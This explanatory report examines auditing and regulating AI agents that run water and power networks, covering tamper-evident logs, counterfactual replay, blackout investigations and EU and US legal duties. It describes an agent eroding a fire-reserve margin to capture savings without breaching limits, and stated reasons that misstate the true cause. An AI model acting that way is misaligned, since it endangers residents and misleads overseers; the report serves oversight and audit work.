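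An optimiser run again with the same inputs, software and settings will normally produce the same plan. For a language model, the record must also include the full instructions, every document the model read, the result of every tool call, and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. Even then, a second run may produce a different decision, so an auditor has to repeat the run many times and count how often each result occurs. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers and has since retired that version, nobody can repeat the decision.

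The log needs separate entries for the acknowledgement of a command and its outcome, because a controller can accept a start command even when a blown fuse keeps the motor from running. It also needs to record the details of the command. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only the required fields could show that an agent changed a tank's setpoint without showing the new level.

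The log should also include refused commands, since twenty refused attempts to close a valve are a warning. An agent should record every planning cycle, including those in which it decides not to act. When the Iberian blackout began in April 2025, only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's media briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). If an agent had controlled those reactors, the entry for the most critical minute might have been blank in a log that recorded only commands.

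### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it without leaving a trace. A hash function calculates a short code from a piece of data, like the fingerprint in the mandate. In a hash chain, the code of each record also depends on the code before it:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), r(t))

where r(t) is record t, h(t) is its code and H is the hash function.

Real codes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the tank level in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The first record uses 0 as its previous code. Suppose the agent stops a pump three times, with 620, 380 and 510 cubic metres in the tank. The gate should have blocked the second stop, because the mandate requires at least 400. To hide the failure, someone changes 380 to 410 in the log.

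| Record | Original level | Original code | Level after the edit | Code that fits the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 | 380 | 600 | 410 | 630 |
| 3 | 510 | 110 | 510 | 040 |

If the editor changes only the level, an auditor who calculates the code for record 2 gets 630, but the stored code is 600. If the editor then changes that code to 630, the mismatch moves to record 3, and so on to the end of the log. Rafy's gate logs its decisions in this kind of chain.

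The toy function is easy to defeat, because a level of 1,380 would produce the same code as 380. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two records with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, also numbers its records, so its checker can report whether a break comes from a missing record, a wrong link or altered content.

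### Proving one record out of a million

To check an old record against the latest code in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every link in between, which may be a million of them. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. The software hashes each record, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single code remains, called the root. For four records with codes a₁ to a₄,

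root = H(H(a₁, a₂), H(a₃, a₄))

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the utility hands over the record, a₄ and H(a₁, a₂). The auditor calculates a₃ from the record, combines it with a₄ and then with H(a₁, a₂), and compares the result with the root. Each time the log doubles in length, the proof needs one more code. A log of a million records needs 20 codes, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes. The auditor receives none of the other 999,999 records. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

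Merkle trees also allow *consistency proofs*, which show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Without them, a utility could show one version of the log to its regulator and another to its insurer. Certificate Transparency, the public record of billions of certificates that secure websites, uses both kinds of proof every day.

### Why the log needs an outside anchor

An administrator who controls the whole log can change 380 to 410 and recalculate the later codes. The log then ends in 040 and passes every internal check. Deleting record 3 also goes undetected, because the remaining chain ends in 600 and is still valid. A chain alone therefore reveals edits made without recalculating the later codes, but not a complete rewrite or a log that someone has cut short.

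The remedy is an *anchor*, a copy of the latest code that someone else keeps. Suppose the utility sends its regulator "3 records, code 110" after the third stop. The rewritten log ends in 040 and the shortened one has only two records, so neither matches what the regulator holds. The regulator learns nothing about the pumps from the code.

The anchor has to be outside the utility's control. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that blocks changes or a public transparency log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the append-only log itself, an outsider still has to trust the operator. It proposes a blockchain but says that timestamping services and other logs may provide similar protection under different assumptions about whom to trust. A utility probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could send each code to its regulator and a neighbouring utility, so that a forger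 would need the help of both.

Records written since the last anchor are unprotected, so with hourly anchors an administrator can rewrite up to an hour of the log without detection. That may be acceptable for Hill Road's pump starts, but for a line-switching order, a gate could anchor the record before it releases the command. An intruder may take over the logging computer itself. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that protects entries written before such a break-in. The computer replaces its secret key after each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's records.

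### Actions that never reach the log

Hash chains protect only the records they contain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines chains, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because some events may never reach the recorder. Zhao therefore argues that auditors should check completeness separately from integrity. A chain also doesn't expose invented records, since false records can be hashed too.

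An agent's own log is weak evidence of what the agent did. *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Xavier and Qiu, 2026) presents a planning tool from Argonne National Laboratory with a "full audit trail", in which the agent's last step is to record everything it did so that a person can review it. This is reasonable for planning studies, because the reviewer can also inspect the code and run it again. On a live network, a reviewer cannot repeat past actions, such as pump starts, to check the log.

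The utility has to compare the log with a record that the agent can't write. Suppose the gate's log contains 96 starts of P-102 in March and a counter on the motor shows 98. The two extra starts could have come from a technician at the station, the local controller, or a laptop plugged in behind the gateway. The utility should also check that each logged start matches a rise in motor current, because a start without one is either a failed command or an invented record.

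Zhao argues that an auditor should begin with the claim to be tested, and specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the decision rule. For example, an auditor can't test "Our agent is safe", but can use the gate's log and the motor counters to test "In March, the agent started the Hill Road pumps no more than six times in any 24 hours". One genuine violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every start and that every start complied. If the auditor has neither a violation nor this evidence, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

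In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each email attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the policy counts only approvals recorded on the separate server that issues permissions, and that server has no matching approval, so the claim that the attachment was approved fails. For another email, the firm had lost an hour of that server's log while moving its storage, so the verdict is undecidable. A regulator should treat an undecidable verdict as a finding in itself, because if missing records counted as a pass, a utility could improve its audit results by losing them.

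### Records that utilities already keep

Utilities don't have to start from nothing. Power companies in particular already record a great deal:

| Record | What it contains | What an agent audit still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-of-events recorder | Changes such as a breaker opening, timed to about a millisecond | The reason for the change |
| NERC standard PRC-002 | Breaker positions, fault waveforms and slower swings at selected places on the transmission grid, with clocks within 2 milliseconds of universal time | The proposal and objective behind a command, and most of the local network |
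| NERC standard CIP-007 | Security events such as successful and failed logins and malicious software | Harmful commands from an agent with valid access |
| IEC 62351-14 | Cybersecurity events from power systems | The network's physical state and the agent's objective |

Engineers designed these records to show how a fault spread or how an intruder got in. An agent that logs in correctly and slowly uses up a safety margin may leave nothing unusual in any of them. They are still useful to an auditor because they come from equipment the agent doesn't control. The utility can link them to the agent's log by including each command's serial number in both, wherever the equipment allows it.

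NERC's standards apply to the bulk power system, not to water networks. A water utility's main evidence is often its data historian, along with flow meters, motor counters and the electricity bill.

### What investigators lacked in 2003 and 2025

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators had to combine recordings from many companies whose clocks disagreed. Some simultaneous events had timestamps as much as seven minutes apart, according to ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* reports that some companies also submitted incomplete data or didn't fully explain when and why their equipment had shut down. The investigators cautioned that it might never be possible to fully prove their theories about the sequence of events.

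NERC (2004) responded with a recommendation to install more time-synchronised recorders where needed. Accurate clocks matter because the order of events separates causes from consequences. Investigators can be sure which of two events came first only if

|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the recorded times and e₁ and e₂ are the largest possible errors of the two clocks. With errors of 2 milliseconds each, events 5 milliseconds apart have a definite order. With errors of several minutes, the whole collapse of a grid can fit inside the uncertainty. A hash chain doesn't help here, because it fixes the order of records within one log but not between logs.

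An auditor who wants to know which of two valves burst a main needs clocks accurate to a fraction of a second, because a pressure wave travels a kilometre in about a second. Most tanks need less precise timing. At Hill Road, an error of a few seconds changes the calculated volume by well under a cubic metre.

In 2003, operators had also lost part of their view of the grid because the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed and the regional coordinator's state estimator was not working. An auditor would need to know what information an agent had in such conditions, so the log should include the state estimate and any warnings about its quality, as well as the agent's decision.

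Clocks and recorders had improved by the time of the grid incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but not enough to provide a complete, accurately timed record. ENTSO-E's briefing lists the loss of 727 megawatts of generation in the province of Badajoz at 12:33:16 and of another 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. If two clocks could each be wrong by a second, their timestamps would not establish which loss came first. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy" and that the panel's sequence of events may omit some disconnections.

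The panel couldn't determine why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. It had to estimate the effect of some disconnections in parts of the grid that transmission operators couldn't fully observe. Digital Substation reports that the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout also couldn't be fully reconstructed, because there were too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed electrical measurements many times a second.

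Even existing data was hard to obtain. In a May 2025 letter to Spain's energy minister, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E complained that distributors and generating companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. Gouverneur's slides in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* report that significant difficulty in getting high-quality data slowed the investigation, and some data was still missing when the panel published its factual report in October. The final report followed in March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

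The Spanish government's committee relied on voluntary cooperation. It reported in June 2025 that it had made 770 requests for information and received answers to most of them. Some measurements came from wrongly calibrated instruments and had to be corrected, some companies lacked the equipment to provide enough detail, and some information never arrived.

These problems occur without AI agents, but agents from several vendors would add more logs in more formats. A network operator should therefore set requirements for clock accuracy, log format and the deadline for handing over records before it lets an agent connect. After a blackout, the owner of the records may have reasons to delay handing them over.

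### Confidentiality and volume

The Spanish committee asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their information. Only one agreed outright. Six asked for confidentiality, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission. The companies had some reason to be careful, because detailed logs can reveal a factory's production, a household's habits, or the power line whose loss would do the most damage.

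Encryption lets a utility preserve evidence without publishing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each record and lets the operator disclose individual events. An auditor could open the record of one pump start and check its place in the tree without reading the rest. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase the contents of old records and still prove that a decision took place, because the chain depends on hashes of the contents, not the encrypted contents themselves.

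A plain hash of a tank level would protect very little, though, because anyone could hash all thousand possible levels and find the one that matched. The software has to mix a random number into each hash and delete that number along with the contents. After erasure, an auditor can still confirm that the gate released a command but can no longer replay the decision. Before erasing anything, the utility should therefore decide how long it needs to be able to replay decisions, within whatever retention period the law sets.

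Records of an agent's commands take up much less space than the measurements it relies on. An agent that issues 1,000 commands a day, each logged in a 5-kilobyte record, produces less than 2 gigabytes of records a year. A grid with 10,000 measuring points, read every four seconds at 8 bytes each, produces about 1.7 gigabytes of measurements a day. To avoid copying the same data thousands of times, the utility can store each set of readings once and put its hash in the record of every command that was based on it.

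Reading the evidence is the larger task. ENTSO-E's factual report drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data and more than 75 experts, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Spain's cybersecurity group collected about 133 gigabytes, and its analysis took more than 1,200 hours of work. An agent's auditor can save time by starting with the moments when a margin was smallest, if the log can be searched for them.

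### When the stated reason isn't the cause

Suppose a language-model agent starts pump P-102 and writes, "The tank is low." An auditor can verify that the log contains this sentence, but not that the tank level led to the decision. The same model generated the explanation, which can leave out the input that led the model to start the pump.

Replaying the decision with one input changed gives better evidence. The auditor does this on a network twin, perhaps 100 times for each case, and might get these results:

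| Input | Runs in which the agent starts the pump |
|---|---|
| As logged: 620 m³, €0.10 per kWh | 97 of 100 |
| Tank fuller: 900 m³, €0.10 per kWh | 95 of 100 |
| Power dearer: 620 m³, €0.30 per kWh | 6 of 100 |

Here the agent started the pump because power was cheap, regardless of the reason it recorded. The same test works for a learned controller that gives no reasons.

However, changing one input at a time can mislead the auditor. If an agent starts the pump whenever the tank is low or power is cheap, and both are true, changing either one alone makes no difference. Neither appears to be a cause, so the auditor also has to change them together. With hundreds of inputs, nobody can test every combination, but the auditor can use the agent's stated reason to decide what to test first.

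An optimiser is easier to examine because the log records its objective and the solver can report which limits prevented further savings. People's reasons are the hardest to recover. According to Zhao, even complete records cannot show what an approver understood or intended. For example, a log can show that an operator spent four seconds on a switching order, but not what she was thinking.

### Finding where savings replaced a safety margin

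An agent can remove a safety margin without crossing a limit, so an auditor who counts breaches will miss it. ENTSO-E's briefing gives the upper voltage limit on the 400-kilovolt grid as 420 kilovolts in Portugal and, on occasion, 435 in Spain. It lists the small gap between Spain's limit and the voltage at which generators disconnect among the causes of the blackout. If a plant disconnects at 440 kilovolts, a reading of 434 is within Spain's limit but leaves a margin of only 6 kilovolts.

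Auditors should therefore track the remaining margin beside the savings. For Hill Road, suppose each day's expensive hours begin with 950 cubic metres in the tank, and the agent's log gives these figures:

| Month | Saving per day, compared with even pumping | Lowest volume | Breaches of the 400 m³ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | €28 | 600 m³ | None |
| February | €28 | 600 m³ | None |
| March | €66 | 400 m³ | None |

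The town keeps 300 cubic metres of water for fires, and the margin above that reserve has fallen from 300 cubic metres to 100. A manager who looked only at the savings and the breaches would miss this and conclude that the agent had become much better in March.

The cause is a tariff change like the one in the earlier tank example. On 1 March the peak price rose from 0.30 to 0.40 euros per kilowatt-hour. This raised the saving on each cubic metre from 8 to 12 cents, above the agent's penalty of 10 cents. Of the extra 38 euros a day, 14 come from the higher saving on the 350 cubic metres the agent was already shifting. The other 24 come from using up 200 cubic metres of margin.

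The auditor can confirm this by replaying the March decisions with the penalty weight raised from 10 cents to 15. In that replay, the agent keeps 600 cubic metres and saves 42 euros a day. The utility can then decide whether 200 cubic metres of spare water are worth 24 euros a day. If the replay still ended at 400 cubic metres, the weight would not explain the result, and the auditor would look next at the demand forecast or the sensors.

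A replay should use the forecasts the agent had at the time, not what happened afterwards. Otherwise, if demand happened to be low, a reckless plan looks sensible and a careful one looks wasteful. The auditor should also replay the worst days and not just typical ones, because an average margin of 250 cubic metres could include an evening with a margin of 100.

All these calculations depend on the log's measurements being right, so the last step is to compare those measurements with independent meters. If both level sensors read 5 per cent high, the log shows 400 cubic metres when the tank holds only 381, and comparing the two sensors won't reveal the error. A separate pressure gauge at the tank's outlet would reveal it, and the electricity meter can confirm whether the utility saved 66 euros a day.

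The auditor should also check when the errors occur. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 5 per cent high on some evenings and correctly on others. If the agent cuts pumping most on the evenings with high readings, part of its saving comes from the fault. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the cheapest plans often depend on such errors. Repairing the sensor would then raise the electricity bill, and the utility should allow for that when it judges the agent's performance the following month.

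## Legal duties and who answers for an agent's actions

An audit log can show what an agent did, but not who is legally responsible for it. An agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so the legal duties fall on the companies and people involved with it. The European Union has set duties specifically for AI in infrastructure, while the US relies mostly on older rules that apply to utilities regardless of the software they use.

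### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act (2024) attaches its strictest duties to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in running the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating (Annex III). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the Hill Road scheduler were high-risk, its vendor would be the provider and the water utility the deployer.

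Four articles matter most for an agent:

- *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify when it became dangerous or when someone changed it substantially.
- *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop it in a safe state.
- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
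- *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

A cancel button that leaves a pump running until the tank overflows would probably not satisfy the rule on stopping. The rule on logs is looser, because Article 12 doesn't list the fields that an infrastructure log must contain. A vendor could probably comply without recording the agent's objective or the plans it rejected. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a margin can shrink slowly. In the earlier audit example, the tank's margin shrank in March. By August, a utility that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the January figures to compare with March's.

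These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The core requirements stayed the same, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026. The law presumes that a system that follows such a standard complies with the matching duties. Until the other standards appear, vendors must work out for themselves what counts as a sufficient log.

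McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, adds that high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties. Vendors update software often, and it isn't obvious how many small updates add up to a significant change.

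### Is a cost optimiser a safety component?

An AI system is probably not high-risk if other equipment keeps the network safe. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from the high-risk category AI that only optimises cost or efficiency and doesn't directly protect the infrastructure. They also advise taking into account any backup that could prevent the harm. The Hill Road scheduler minimises electricity costs and has level switches as a backup, so on this reading it isn't high-risk.

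The same guidelines also contain an argument for the opposite answer. They treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow, partly because the analysis doesn't directly trigger changes that could affect safety. A scheduler that starts and stops pumps is closer to the AI that adjusts traffic lights. The Act as adopted in 2024 also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, even if its purpose isn't protective. An agent that can drain a fire reserve fits that wording. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

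The answer changes if the utility comes to depend on the agent for safety. Suppose the utility removes the level switches because the agent has kept the tank above 400 cubic metres for two years. The agent then prevents the harm as well as saving money, and is much more likely to be a safety component. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the utility could take on those duties by removing the switches.

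Adding human approval doesn't avoid the high-risk classification, because under the draft guidelines it depends on the system's intended purpose. Splitting an agent into modules, such as one for costs and one for tank levels, doesn't avoid it either if the modules together serve a high-risk purpose. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft, counts software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes software that detects them for an operator to check, but both descriptions could fit the same product. In water, an AI pressure sensor is high-risk, but an agent that lowers the pressure to save energy may not be, even though the agent is more likely to leave a hilltop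 without water.

The fire reserve raises a further difficulty. The draft's test is whether the AI protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a half-empty tank is physically undamaged. A strict reading could therefore exclude even an agent whose only job is to preserve the reserve. That reading is probably wrong, because the Act's recital also mentions the health and safety of people.

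To be high-risk, an agent must also be used by an organisation that its government has designated as critical, so an agent that is high-risk in a city could be exempt in a village. The software must also count as AI. Separate Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some programs based on established optimisation methods. This may exclude a conventional pump optimiser, even if it can drain a tank as fast as a neural network can.

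South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes systems used in energy supply and drinking-water production if they could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, provide human supervision and document what they did. A system doesn't need a protective function to fall into the category, so a dosing agent at a plant like Hwaseong could be included even if its goal was to save chemicals. A pump scheduler further down the network is a less certain case, because the law refers to the production of drinking water.

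### Certified operators on the US grid

The companies that run the North American transmission grid bear the legal duties. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. The operator must also ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An agent that switched a line every five minutes could make five changes between two assessments, so meeting the legal minimum does not replace checking each command.

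Under PER-003, the people in real-time operating positions must hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an agent can't fill one of these positions. But a person doesn't have to issue every command. Certified operators already supervise automatic generation control without approving each target. The standards therefore allow an agent to act as long as a certified person is on duty and the company can still meet its obligations.

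It is less clear whether other companies must obey an agent's instructions. TOP-001 obliges power plants and local utilities to follow a transmission operator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. But NERC defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a plant might reasonably ask whether it has to obey a command that an agent sends by itself. A grid company should settle this by agreement before it connects the agent.

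NERC's cybersecurity rules, known as CIP, apply to computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They clearly cover an agent that can open breakers but may not cover one that reviews the next day's maintenance requests, even though a bad approval can weaken the grid. For the most important systems, CIP-004 requires background checks and training for people with access, CIP-005 restricts remote connections, and CIP-010 requires companies to record installed software and authorise changes.

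These rules apply awkwardly to language models. CIP-010 was written to catch changes such as a new version of a program. But an engineer can alter an agent's behaviour just as much by rewriting two sentences of its instructions, and it is debatable whether instructions count as software. A careful company would put them under the same change control without waiting for an auditor to decide.

Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, so these duties carry real weight. Most local power lines fall outside them, however.

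### Licensed operators in water

US states license the people who run drinking-water systems, following minimum standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 1999. A state that ignores the standards can lose a fifth of its main federal grant for drinking-water projects. Each system must have a certified operator in charge, and one must be available on every shift. Staff need certification if they make decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health.

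An agent that sets a chlorine dose or decides how much water stays in a tank makes decisions of this kind, but it can't take the certification exam. The natural reading is that the certified operator remains responsible and uses the agent as equipment, like a conventional dosing controller. That reading is plausible only if she understands the agent's limits and can overrule it.

An operator who must be "available" doesn't necessarily have to be on site. If the state's rules allow her to be on call, a small utility could run an agent overnight with nobody in the building. But if she needs 40 minutes to reach the station and the tank will hit its reserve in 30, the utility has met the staffing rule without having anyone who can get there in time to prevent the harm.

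### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

State regulators are trying to find out which AI their utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report their use of AI twice a year. The first reports were due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about any utility's agents, although some headlines called it an audit.

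The utilities have to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. The Hill Road scheduler would therefore be on the list even if it weren't a safety component. On a plain reading, a conventional optimiser would be too.

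Known uses in New York include predicting outages, inspecting equipment, answering customers and finding spare capacity for large new connections. None involves an agent that commands breakers or pumps. The inventories may reveal one, if the utilities know what their vendors have built into recent updates.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review of utilities' AI use. In October 2026, its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for one that would include how much human oversight each system has and what role outside vendors play. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Attorney General William Tong said that utilities are known to use AI, but how much they use it isn't public.

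### One empty tank and four possible defendants

Suppose the level switches at Hill Road fail, and the utility keeps the scheduler running while it waits for spare parts. A vendor built this scheduler on another company's language model. One evening an operator approves the scheduler's request to let the tank fall to 320 cubic metres instead of the usual 400. The scheduler should start a pump when the tank reaches 320, but the software has stopped responding. The tank loses 100 cubic metres an hour, so 48 minutes later it holds 240, which is 60 below the fire reserve. A fire then breaks out, the hydrants run dry, and two houses burn down.

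| Party | What it would have to show | Records that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | It had good reason to run the agent without its fallback, and responded properly to the falling level | Repair orders, the mandate, the alarm log |
| Vendor | It had tested this version and warned customers what happens if the scheduler freezes | The version's fingerprint, test reports, the instructions for use, the heartbeat log |
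| Model developer | The model worked as documented, and the developer had announced any change to it | Version history, the requests the model received and its replies |
| Operator | She had authority to lower the limit, and the request gave no sign of the danger | The mandate, the approval screen as she had it, the time she spent on it |

The utility is in the weakest position. It knew that the switches were broken, and the tank passed the 300 mark 36 minutes before the fire. If the log contains a low-level alarm from that moment, someone could have started a pump by hand. The vendor may share the blame for the freeze, but the fallback was meant to cover an agent that stops working.

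The operator's legal position depends on what information the request contained. If it gave a lowest volume of 320 and omitted the broken switches, she had no way to judge the risk. If the mandate didn't let her lower the limit, the gate should have rejected the change, and the question is why it didn't. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, though she could still lose her licence.

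The model developer would be hardest to hold responsible. If the vendor's own program froze while waiting for a reply, the model may have played no part in the failure. The developer would have more to explain if it replaced the model without notice and the new one stopped producing usable commands. Neither company could prove its version of events without the stored requests and replies.

The homeowners would also have to show that the missing water made a difference. Sixty cubic metres supplies a hose line at 2,000 litres a minute for half an hour. The fire brigade's record of when its crews arrived and when the pressure dropped would show whether that half-hour could have saved the houses.

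Whether anyone pays then depends on the country. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The owners of the two houses could use it to claim against the vendor without proving negligence, but they would have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage. The maker of a defective component, such as the language model, can be liable too. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, so a vendor that no longer has its logs may lose the case. The directive excludes damage to property used only for business, so the owner of a warehouse would need another legal basis for a claim.

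In New York, the owners might recover nothing from the utility. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), the state's highest court heard a claim from the owner of a warehouse that burned after a water company failed to keep enough pressure at the hydrants. It dismissed the claim because the company's contract was with the city and didn't give each resident a right to sue. Many other states follow the same rule. The utility's regulator could still act, but a company that won't have to compensate the victims has less reason to pay to keep its tank full.

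### Do agents need rules of their own?

Those who think existing law is enough argue that the utility stays responsible whatever tools it uses. Dziho (2026) calls AI a tool, not a replacement for operators, and advises companies to fit it into the existing NERC framework. He does so in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. His demonstration gives a reason for keeping operators. A model that predicted which points of a test network would have voltage problems was 84 per cent accurate but missed five of the 21 points that had them.

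Schlottmann, writing for a compliance contractor, similarly argues in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI leaves grid companies' basic obligations unchanged, and that they should be able to prove control of it with ordinary evidence such as inventories, access lists and version histories.

This position is practical because a duty to keep the fire reserve full applies equally whether the utility relies on a neural network, a spreadsheet or an employee, so nobody has to argue about what counts as AI or as a safety component. It also leaves responsibility with the organisation that chose the agent and can disconnect it.

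On the other side, an official at New York's Department of Public Service described the possible failure of AI in infrastructure as a new category of risk, according to WXXI News. Holding people responsible after the event does little to deter them from risking rare disasters. In the earlier example, draining the reserve broke even at one fire every 1,700 years, and a manager could collect the savings for a whole career without facing a penalty. NERC's standards bind grid companies but not the vendors whose updates change an agent's behaviour. A regulator also can't hold a utility to account for an agent the regulator doesn't know exists.

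The first side is right about who should answer for an agent's actions, but the second is right that the current rules leave out necessary detail. A general duty to run a reliable network doesn't specifically require a utility to log an agent's objective or test whether a stop order cancels waiting commands. Regulators could add such requirements to existing reliability standards and water licences, and apply them to any software that can command equipment. That would avoid the EU's problem, where the duties depend on whether someone describes the software as protective or cost-saving.

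### What regulators reward

Regulators also influence the objective that a utility gives its agent. Many US states let utilities pass fuel costs on to customers, so the utilities have little reason to save fuel. Where regulators fix prices for several years, a utility keeps what it saves until the next review. In England and Wales, the water regulator Ofwat commonly lets companies keep about half of any saving and pass the rest on to customers. It also sets rewards and penalties for results such as leakage and supply interruptions.

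In simplified form, the company's gain from an agent is

G = kS − Σ bᵢmᵢ

where S is the saving, k is the share that the company keeps, mᵢ is a measured failure such as minutes without supply, and bᵢ is the penalty for each unit of it. A shrinking fire reserve adds to S but appears in none of the mᵢ. In the audit example, the Hill Road agent saved an extra 24 euros a day by using up 200 cubic metres of margin. With k at one half, the utility would earn 12 euros a day from this, or nearly 4,400 euros a year, and its performance figures would stay perfect until the fire.

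The usual measure of grid reliability, SAIDI, also has gaps. It is the average time customers spend without power in a year, calculated by dividing the customer-minutes lost by the number of customers. On a network with 10,000 customers, a one-hour outage for 500 of them and a ten-hour outage for 50 each add 3 minutes. An agent that minimised SAIDI would treat the two as equal, though ten hours without power is much more dangerous for someone on a home ventilator. Many regulators also exclude major storms from the figure, so such an agent would gain nothing by preparing for them.

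Claire Coleman, Connecticut's consumer counsel, told WSHU that savings from AI must not come at the expense of safety or reliability. A regulator could build this into the formula by crediting only the savings a utility makes without reducing its margins. For the Hill Road tank, the regulator would count 42 euros a day instead of 66, and the agent's owner would no longer profit from the missing 200 cubic metres.
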